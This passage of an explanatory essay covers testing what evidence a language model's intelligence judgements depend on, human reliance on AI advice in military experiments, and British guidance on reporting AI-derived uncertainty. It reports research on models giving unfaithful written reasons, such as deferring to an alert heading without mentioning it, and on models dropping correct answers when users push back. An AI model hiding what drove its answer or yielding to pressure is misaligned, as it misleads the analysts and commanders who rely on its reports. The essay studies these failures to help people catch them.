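The intercept features prominently in the model's reasons but made almost no difference, while the heading made a large difference and is missing from them. The heading is only a guess by the person or system that wrote the alert, not evidence. The operator in Palantir's video also started from an alert that already described an enemy as massing.

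A model's answers can vary between runs of the same file, so a few runs aren't enough. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of "battalion" answers with and without an item, and the analyst runs each version *n* times, the 95% interval for the item's effect is roughly

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 runs each, the heading's effect is between 12 and 38 percentage points. With 20 runs each and the same shares, the range would be −3 to 53, so the heading might have had no effect.

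Removing the intercept might also have made no difference because the video's caption names the same battalion. In that case, the analyst has to remove both. An analyst can test every combination of five items, since there are only 32, but forty items have about a trillion combinations. It makes sense to remove reports in groups that share an origin.

Altering an item can show more than removing it. If the analyst changes 31 tanks to ten in a report, the model's answer should move towards a smaller unit. If the model still writes "battalion" and adds that the other tanks must be under the trees, the count was not the reason for its answer. The analyst must keep the altered reports separate from the real database, or somebody may later cite the false count as real.

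These tests show what evidence the answer depends on, but that evidence may still be false. If the enemy staged the radio call to mislead eavesdroppers, a model that gives the intercept the weight a genuine one deserves will pass every test and still give the wrong answer.

### Reordering the file and arguing the other side

Under Bayes's rule, the order of the reports makes no difference, because multiplying their likelihood ratios in any order gives the same product. If the analyst shuffles the reports, leaving the dates on them, and the model's answer changes, the change is an error. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input. An analyst who gets "battalion" when the tank count comes first and "storage site" when it comes twentieth shouldn't pass on either answer. If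 the answer stays the same, the analyst has ruled out only this kind of error.

The analyst should next ask for the strongest argument that the wood is a storage site, using a new session because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it. The second argument will probably be fluent too, so the fluency of the first should carry little weight. The analyst should look for any report that appears only in the second argument, and for evidence that would distinguish between the two readings. For example, warm engines on a thermal image would count against storage, and a drone could look for them tonight.

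A model may also abandon a correct answer merely because the user seems to doubt it. The analyst can check for this by challenging the model just as hard on a question whose answer is known. Arguing the other side, like Heuer's table, tests only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

### Ten runs that agree

Ten identical answers from running the same question ten times should not count as ten independent votes, because the same thing can mislead the model in every run. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first. In 90% of files, the model interprets the reports correctly and gives the right answer in 95% of runs. In the other 10%, something misleads it, such as the heading on the alert, and it gives the wrong answer in 95% of runs. A single answer then has an 86% chance of being right.

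If all ten runs agree, the chance that the reading is right rises to 90%. Adding more runs can't raise it further, because a model that misreads the file does so as consistently as one that reads it correctly. If the runs were independent and each right 86% of the time, agreement among all ten would put the odds that they were right at tens of millions to one.

A second company's model is a better check, but usually not by much. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train one model on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors. Michael sensibly wants several models on the Pentagon's networks so that it doesn't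 depend on one supplier. But if ChatGPT and Grok both read the heading "possible attack force", their agreement isn't corroboration, though the drone's thermal image would be.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the model answers "battalion" in six runs and "storage site" in four, the commander shouldn't get a brief based on only one of the six.

### What written reasons are good for

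A model's reasons are still worth asking for, because an analyst can check them even if they don't explain how the model reached its answer. The sentence about the call sign may have had nothing to do with why the model wrote "battalion", but it led the analyst to an intercept that turned out to be four months old. An answer of "battalion, 80%" alone would not have done that. Similarly, a judge may reach a verdict on instinct and find the grounds for it afterwards, but a higher court can still test those grounds.

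Written working is also more informative about some tasks than others. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI models, argued this in a 2025 post titled *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the usual name for written working). They repeated the hint experiments with clues that a model could use only after a long calculation, and the working almost always showed the calculation. A model that has to match 31 vehicles against several units' strengths and movements will probably have to write some of that down, but it can defer to a heading without writing anything. An analyst can therefore rely on the working more as evidence of a long chain of steps than as evidence that the model had no simple bias.

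Splitting a question into parts also made models' reasoning more faithful, according to Young's account of work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate the question into a program, which then computed the answer, so the stated steps were the ones that produced it. This would work for comparing a tank count with a table of unit strengths, but nobody can write a program that computes what an enemy general intends.

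A model's working is worth keeping even if nobody reads it at first. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and so leave more out. The keyword search is also a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But the gap is large, and an officer who reads only a one-page brief sees neither the working nor most of the final answer.

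Defenders of these tools also point out, fairly, that people give unfaithful reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. A human analyst who has read the heading "possible attack force" may be just as unaware of its effect, and can't forget it and reread the file. But testers can measure the heading's effect on a model by running it on the same file a hundred times with the heading and a hundred times without it.

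## Experiments on people given advice they cannot check

An analyst who can't tell why a model wrote "battalion" still has to accept the answer or set it aside, and either choice can be a mistake. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong advice, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject its good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

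*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. A person who approves everything from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will never catch a mistake. To measure appropriate reliance, experimenters therefore have to give people some wrong advice and count how often they accept it.

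### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn report one of the largest experiments of this kind on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

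In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no recommendation and their first answer was final.

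People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle to beginners who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits. The 16% figure may be based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

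Switching could be the right choice, because half of the eight kinds of advice were correct. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would average 2.5. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested algorithm, so some of the switching may have been sensible. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people switch in the right direction. Among those who did badly in practice, about half of the switches that mattered were improvements for people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for people with the most.

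### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

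The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the paper's total of 1,592 rounds is close to the expected number of all rounds with AI advice, which is about 1,580 for 702 civilians doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them. The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the correct advice from the start and so had nothing to reject. This would have happened often among the cadets, who got 77% of their practice rounds right.

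The difference on wrong advice looks sounder, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who got 52% of their practice rounds right. The civilians also answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets took the test for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at risk.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting system

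*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, came closer to real conditions. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) on what appears to be the same study, one of the researchers writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system.

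This result and the officers' account that people approved Lavender's targets in seconds could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The experiment measured soldiers' choices when nobody was demanding more targets, while the officers described a practice that the army had authorised and superiors who shouted for more names. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standing procedures can make people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator is biased.

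A preference for human sources also isn't an error in itself. Whether the soldiers were wrong to reject the system's advice depends on whether the advice was right, and a soldier may reasonably want better evidence before killing bystanders. The study's remedy, adding explanations, reduced the soldiers' aversion and, according to the abstract, made them evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But if explanations make people more likely to accept any advice, good or bad, they will lead people to accept more bad advice.

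### When two heads are worse than one

Most experiments on AI advice have nothing to do with war, but there are enough to show a pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of scores within the groups. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

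Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both effects. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with its advice. It also identified birds with 73% accuracy, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

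An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. But the overall pattern matches the 2024 result, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

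These averages suggest that a human reviewer does not automatically make a model safer. If the model is better than its reviewer at recognising tanks, the reviewer's corrections will on average make the results worse. For legal or moral reasons, an army may still want a person to decide on a strike, but that person's job is to judge whether the strike is justified, and they shouldn't also be the main protection against false detections.

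### Explanations that persuade in both directions

One way to help reviewers decide when to trust the model is to show them its reasons. Several early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people using them. In one study, people spotted deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. Anything that made those people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

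Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone who got advice saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

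On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence. The model alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw an explanation of the model's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. But the average hid the fact that, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped a little even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

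An invented example shows how explanations can do harm overall. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Users accept 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Otherwise they set its advice aside and work out the case themselves, and then they are right 60% of the time. Their final accuracy is

$$0.80\times0.95+(0.80\times0.05+0.20\times0.30)\times0.60=0.820$$

Users who see the model's advice are right 82% of the time, slightly more often than the model (80%) and far more often than users working alone (60%). But if they accepted every correct answer and replaced every wrong one with their own, they would be right 92% of the time, so they add only two of the 12 percentage points they could add to the model's accuracy.

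Now suppose the model explains itself, and acceptance rises to 98% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones:

$$0.80\times0.98+(0.80\times0.02+0.20\times0.15)\times0.60\approx0.812$$

Accuracy falls to 81.2%, although users now accept more of the correct advice. In 1,000 cases, they accept 170 wrong answers instead of 140. In all 170, a commander would see a person and a machine agree and might mistake that for corroboration.

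The same explanations would look useful with a better model. If the model were right 95% of the time, they would raise the users' accuracy from 94.0% to 94.7%. An experimenter who compared only those two numbers would recommend the explanations, even though the model alone would be more accurate. This may be why *AutoAnalysis* reports that AI helped people more when it came with explanations. Its comparison is with people working alone, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations.

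Longer and more fluent explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to another model's predictions about people's income and whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy, or how often they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

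Showing the model's confidence is the quickest remedy to use, since people only have to read a number. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that seeing this number led people to follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations changed little. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit across the studies they combined in 2024. Some of this disagreement may come from poor calibration, which Bansal and colleagues had to correct in their model's confidence scores before using them. Even a calibrated score misleads when the target is much rarer in practice than in the test images, as with the missile launchers, and an analyst who trusted it would be worse off than one who never saw it.

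Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words that supported the rival answer, either every time or only when the model's confidence was low. Highlighting them only at low confidence made people agree with the model less often in those cases, as intended. But their accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because people who doubted the model still didn't know the right answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "Top-2" assistance, which apparently showed people the model's two leading answers, on 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. It rose by 5.3 points on those the model had got wrong, a difference that could easily be chance, so the assistance did no measurable harm on those questions but gave little help.

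Dividing the work looks more promising. In the same study, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this imbalance. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but cautions that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. In the tank battalion case, an analyst could count the vehicles in the image without knowing the model's count or which unit it had named. The analyst's mistakes would then be less likely to follow the model's.

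Recording one's own judgement first should help for the same reason. But both aircraft experiments required it of everyone, so neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording a judgement first also takes as much time as doing the work without a model. The online workers needed about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a logic question, and an intelligence file takes far longer. But it leaves a record of what the analyst thought before the model had any influence. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, raises the question of how agencies can audit that influence. Comparing the first judgement with the final one is a simple way to do it.

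The evidence for forced delays is even weaker. Designers call a delay, or any other feature that makes users stop and think, a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several in AI-assisted writing and found that overreliance differed significantly between some of them but not others. Writers checking a draft are in a very different position from analysts checking a target. The US Army wanted a pace that allows 72 seconds per targeting decision. A 30-second delay would use more than 40% of that time and achieve little if the analyst had nothing new to look at.

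Of these remedies, only training has been tested on working intelligence analysts in a randomised experiment. In *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts' discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave a brief course to analysts employed by the US government in 2024. The course made them better at distinguishing AI-generated images from real ones. That would help with faked satellite pictures, but recognising bad advice is a different skill. The researchers also note that earlier training had helped people detect fakes without helping them recognise real images as real. Similarly, a course on a model's known failures could simply make analysts more suspicious, so that they reject more good advice along with the bad.

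The earlier arithmetic shows why suspicion alone improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose a remedy lowers acceptance to 90% of the model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Users now catch many more mistakes, but their final accuracy rises only from 82.0% to 82.8%, because they are right only 60% of the time when they work alone. If they could order a new image whenever they rejected the model's answer, and be right 90% of the time in those cases, accuracy would reach 88.2%. They would need a new image in 18% of cases, so whether the remedy is practical depends largely on how long it takes to get one.

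### From volunteers to analysts under pressure

The percentages from these experiments won't transfer to an intelligence unit, and some of them are probably too optimistic. In the aircraft tests, half of the kinds of advice were wrong, whereas an analyst may work for weeks with a model that is nearly always right and stop expecting mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Bansal's volunteers also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could adjust their trust in the model. An analyst may wait months to find out whether a building was a barracks, or never find out.

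Expertise probably helps analysts. The cadets accepted less wrong advice than the civilians, and *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But the expertise has to be relevant to the question. An imagery analyst who knows tanks can object when a detector marks a haystack as a tank. The same analyst may be no better than a volunteer at judging whether a pattern of phone calls belongs to a militant, because nobody can practise that judgement with reliable feedback.

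Pressure is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. A seven-second limit makes people hurry, but it doesn't create the fatigue of a night shift or the fear of contradicting a colonel. The CIA article warns that analysts with a heavy workload may accept AI-written text uncritically, which is plausible but isn't an experimental result. Experiments on intelligence work itself can be very small. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants analysed 50 media articles, some with an AI tool and some without.

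The aircraft experiments measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. They left out another kind of automation bias, errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some Centcom staff allegedly made this error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag outdated records. An experimenter could test for it by giving analysts a file with an obvious fault and software that doesn't mention it.

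A unit can measure how its own analysts compare with these volunteers by mixing cases with known answers into a training exercise, attaching wrong advice to some of them, and counting how often analysts accept it. If they accept 70 out of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for their true rate is roughly 61% to 79%, which is precise enough to show whether they have a serious problem. The unit also has to count how often they accept correct advice, since analysts who rejected everything would pass a test made up only of wrong advice. Repeating the exercise with explanations added would show whether they help analysts tell good advice from bad or only make them more willing to agree.

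## The British study of AI-derived intelligence and senior decision-makers

The volunteers in these experiments saw the AI's advice directly, but a minister usually reads a report by an analyst who has weighed the model's output against other evidence. The analyst therefore has to decide how much of the model's uncertainty to pass on, and in what words.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is a study of this problem for the British government. The researchers worked for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ commissioned the study with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council.

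### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

The study ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government talked through their decisions in a made-up election security crisis. The officials received outputs from an imaginary classifier, which the researchers had designed to be technically plausible.

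The officials questioned these outputs much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted those results supported by sources that people could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They would have used the outputs to start an investigation and decide where to look next, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. One official could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model".

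Their distinction between events and causes is close to the one between detecting tanks and knowing what the tanks are for, and it makes sense for a classifier, which learns to attach labels. But a model used only to start investigations can still do harm. Hughes and colleagues warn that a model tuned to familiar patterns may keep looking in the same places, and that an early AI report of an imminent attack may keep influencing decision-makers after human analysts have found a lower risk.

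The request for interpretable support also needs some care, because a source can be easy to interpret but not independent of the model's evidence. An analyst's clear paragraph about the same photograph the model used may corroborate the model's output less than a radar detector that nobody can interpret.

The exercise has serious limits as evidence. The participants knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it. One of the others said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." All 16 people took part in one discussion, so their opinions weren't independent. No second group received the same findings from a human source, so the study can't measure how much trust the officials withheld because the source was AI. The experiment on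 Israeli soldiers did make this kind of comparison and also found more trust in human sources.

The study also left out tactical decisions, intelligence from allies, the use of AI to justify warrants, and adversaries who tamper with AI systems. Its results therefore don't show how an officer would treat a target on a screen. They also don't show whether the officials' suspicion led to better decisions, because an invented crisis about an imaginary classifier had no right answers. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. If they do, that would show that officials had got used to the models, not that the models deserved more trust.

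### What naval analysts said about their tools

People who work with AI tools every day have had more chance to learn when the tools fail. For *Trustable AI*, a 2021 article, Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from people with naval intelligence experience. Four described events that made the person gain trust in an AI tool, and five described events that made the person lose it. The researchers then checked each story against about a dozen factors that might affect trust.

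Whether people could understand the tool came up in eight of the nine stories, including all five about losing trust. The tool's usefulness came up in six. Errors and false alarms came up in only three, all about losing trust. One participant explained that submarine warfare consists of "dealing with ambiguous information", so some mistakes were to be expected.

The people who came to trust the tool often knew what to trust it for. One of them, who collected signals intelligence, found that a system was poor at classifying signals but good at flagging ones a person might have missed, and adapted to this. The senior officials in London wanted to use their imaginary classifier in the same way, but they had to form their view in one sitting, while the collector had watched a real system succeed and fail.

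Another story that Dorton and Harper heard shows that a brief explanation is sometimes enough. On an aircraft carrier training off Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft, and the officer in charge nearly called the whole ship to battle stations. The aircraft could not have been there. The software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out, but the sailor didn't know this and took the label to mean something like "probably". One sentence about the setting would have prevented the mistake, without any explanation of the software's inner workings. The sailor's section needed half the deployment to win back the officer's trust.

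Nine remembered incidents are too few to show how often a lack of explanation destroys trust, or even that it caused the loss of trust in these cases. The longer article, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), again found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in trust. It also reported that other people, such as those who develop a tool or use its outputs, often affect trust.

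Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Trustable AI*, one analyst trusted a tool before trying it because trusted colleagues already used it. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, quotes a user who would trust an AI more if its interface looked "pretty sleek, user friendly". A report on AI-derived intelligence should therefore be judged by how well its readers' confidence matches the quality of the evidence, not by how confident it makes them.

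### Words for probability and words for confidence

British analysts already had rules for expressing uncertainty, largely because of an earlier failure over Iraqi weapons. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several of the government's key judgements about those weapons hadn't reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. In response, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team now sets standards for a community of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

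One of these standards is the Probability Yardstick. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven terms:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
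| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't come from quantitative data. That reason applies less to a detector with measured error rates, although the other numbers in the calculation may still be guesses.

The second standard is the analytical confidence rating, which is high, moderate or low and describes how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. Someone who has counted a pack of cards and someone holding an unfamiliar pack might both put the chance of drawing a red card at 50%. The second person has a much weaker basis for that figure and would change it after drawing five black cards in a row.

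Analysts base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For example, a model's untested error rate would count against the information, and an enemy who had just started repainting his vehicles would make the situation more changeable.

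### From error rates to one rating

Hughes and colleagues want the analyst to simplify a model's record in two steps before it reaches a minister. The analyst starts with several technical measures, such as precision and recall at different thresholds, along with the origins of the model and its training data. The first step reduces these to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, or how steadily it has performed. Consistency matters because models can get worse over time, which happened in 91% of cases in research that the study cites.

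In the second step, the analyst combines accuracy and consistency into one rating of "statistical confidence" in the model's outputs, which helps in choosing a Yardstick term and writing the confidence statement. The minister reads only the finished judgement, but anyone who wants the technical details can ask for them. Hughes and colleagues call this a layered approach and suggest putting the details in an annex.

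The word "confidence" could now mean any of three things. A detector may give an object a confidence score of 0.83, the model may have a high statistical confidence rating because it has done well in tests, and the analyst may still have low analytical confidence in the judgement. A minister who hears only that "confidence is high" can't tell which the speaker means.

### One launcher in a wood

The province with 20 missile launchers in 10,000 image tiles can supply an example. A detector working on photographs and another working on radar images have both flagged the same tile. A report to ministers might read:

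"A mobile missile launcher was likely in the wood at 06:40 on 3 May. Analytical confidence is low, because the number of launchers in the province is uncertain and a metal-skinned decoy could deceive both sensors. A low drone flight would probably settle the question. Two AI models found the object, one in a satellite photograph and one in a radar image. No other source reports it. An analyst has examined both images and cannot tell whether the object is a launcher or a decoy. If it is a launcher, it is unlikely to fire in the next 48 hours. Analytical confidence in this judgement is also low. Analysts based it on the unit's past exercises and current radio silence, without using the models."

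"Likely" comes from the earlier calculation, in which a flag from the first detector multiplies the odds by 90 and a flag from the second by 16. If the province contains *N* launchers, each in a different tile, the odds that this tile holds one are

$$\frac{N}{10{,}000-N}\times90\times16$$

With 20 launchers, the probability is 74%, just inside "likely". With only 5 it is 42%, a "realistic possibility", and with 40 it is 85%, "highly likely". Decoys could change the probability even more, since the 80 metal-skinned decoys in the earlier example lowered it to 18%, "highly unlikely".

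Confidence is rated low because of these doubts. If agents on the ground confirmed that there were 20 launchers and no decoys, the probability would still be 74%, but confidence in it could rise to high. If the drone found wheels and a crew, the probability would rise too.

The sentence about firing has its own rating because it is about a different question. The models' error rates don't apply to it, and a reader shouldn't treat it as a machine's prediction. Neither sentence is a recommendation to strike, and a minister would want the drone flight before approving a strike.

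### What one rating leaves out

The obvious objection to a single rating is that it combines errors with very different consequences. Suppose that testers try two detectors on a set of images, half of which show launchers:

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 1% |
| Accuracy in the test | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are correct in the province | 1% | 14% |
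| Launchers missed in the province, out of 20 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

If both detectors have performed steadily for years, they get the same rating for accuracy, consistency and statistical confidence. That single rating doesn't help users choose the detector that suits their decision. A minister who asks whether a particular flag is a real launcher should much prefer the cautious detector, but a general who wants to send a convoy down a road with no flags on it should prefer the sensitive one, because it misses far fewer launchers.

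A record of consistency also doesn't show how a detector will perform when conditions change. A detector may have worked well through five years of peace because nobody was trying to fool it. Hughes and colleagues excluded tampering with AI systems from their study, and neither of their two measures would show how well a detector handles a new type of decoy.

Analysts may also count the same weakness twice. The National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence staff, notes that the factors behind a probability matter equally for the confidence level, which confuses both analysts and readers. The 74% already allows for the detectors' known false alarms. An analyst who also lowers the confidence rating for those false alarms makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The rating should fall only for doubts that the calculation left out, such as whether anyone measured the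 false-alarm rate in woodland.

Still, the exercise shows why the researchers wanted something simple. When the officials discussed technical details, those who didn't understand them dropped out of the conversation. A page of error rates could easily have the same effect on a minister. According to the study, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs during the pandemic. One participant thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it required any skill.

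The layered approach answers part of the objection, but it depends on readers knowing what to ask for. In the exercise, only a minority asked for details such as how the models had been trained. Any weakness that could change the decision therefore belongs in the main text. The launcher report reasonably omits recall, but it would be misleading if it omitted the decoy. PHIA's confidence statement already has room for a sentence describing such a weakness, and that sentence is more useful to a minister than the rating it explains.

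Simplified ratings can also cause trouble when one report builds on another, because badly communicated uncertainty can lead to compound errors (Dhami, 2018). Suppose one agency reports that a launcher is probably in the wood, at 70%. A second agency takes the launcher as given and reports that it probably belongs to a particular brigade, also at 70%. The chance that a launcher from that brigade is in the wood is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Each agency's judgement rates as "likely", but the combined claim is only a "realistic possibility".

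### When to mention the model

Most participants in the study thought that a finished report would usually need to say only that AI had been used, because the analyst is responsible for checking the model and allowing for its errors. The researchers also heard that a detailed description of a tool might lead readers to give the tool too much weight and disregard other sources. The researchers did not think every use of AI needed a label, and wanted PHIA to set a threshold for when one is required.

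A simple way to find that threshold is to remove the model's output and see whether the judgement changes. Without the two detectors, the chance of a launcher in that tile would be 0.2%, so the report has to mention them. If a model first translated one of 30 intercepts and a linguist then redid the translation, removing the model's version would not change the judgement, so a note in the file is enough.

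By this test, one of the study's examples looks doubtful. The study lists corroborating sources as a case where AI's role may be too minor to mention. If corroboration by a model raised an analyst's confidence from low to moderate, the reader should know that the increase came from the model. The test also misses models that select what analysts read. If software picked 50 reports out of 100,000, removing any of the 50 won't show an analyst what was in the other 99,950. A report of "no sign" of an attack should therefore mention that a model did the search.

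### What has happened since 2024

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. PHIA should write guidance on standard terms and on when to disclose the use of AI, and analysts should present technical information in layers. The UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy should identify the training that analysts need. Ministers, officials and their staff should get basic briefings on AI, and experts should offer them short, optional briefings just before important decisions. The government should also set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence.

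In a government news story from April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. There is no public sign that the government has since adopted any of the six recommendations, though it may have done so without announcing it, because much of this work is secret.

The rules that PHIA published in March 2025 would have been a natural place for the new guidance. PHIA's explanation of the Yardstick and confidence ratings doesn't mention AI, and neither do the Common Analytical Standards it issued the same day (PHIA, 2025). Under those standards, analysts should record any methods they use and "may make reference to them in the product". So an analyst who used a model should record that for auditors, but can choose whether to tell the minister.

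Several of the standards' general rules still apply to AI. Analysts should consider the age of their information, such as an old label, and the possibility of deception, such as a metal decoy. They should also keep a fully referenced version of each report, including contradictory evidence that affects a judgement. But the standards contain no agreed terms for describing a model's reliability and no threshold for disclosure, so two departments could describe the same detector differently.

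Analysts' training also seems to lag behind their use of AI. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, writes that most analysts already use information AI has helped collect or process, but that many can't judge what the tools are doing. His essay hasn't been peer reviewed and draws on earlier publications rather than a survey of British analysts, so it can't show how many need training. He wants analysts to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resembles the case in front of them, and what its output represents.

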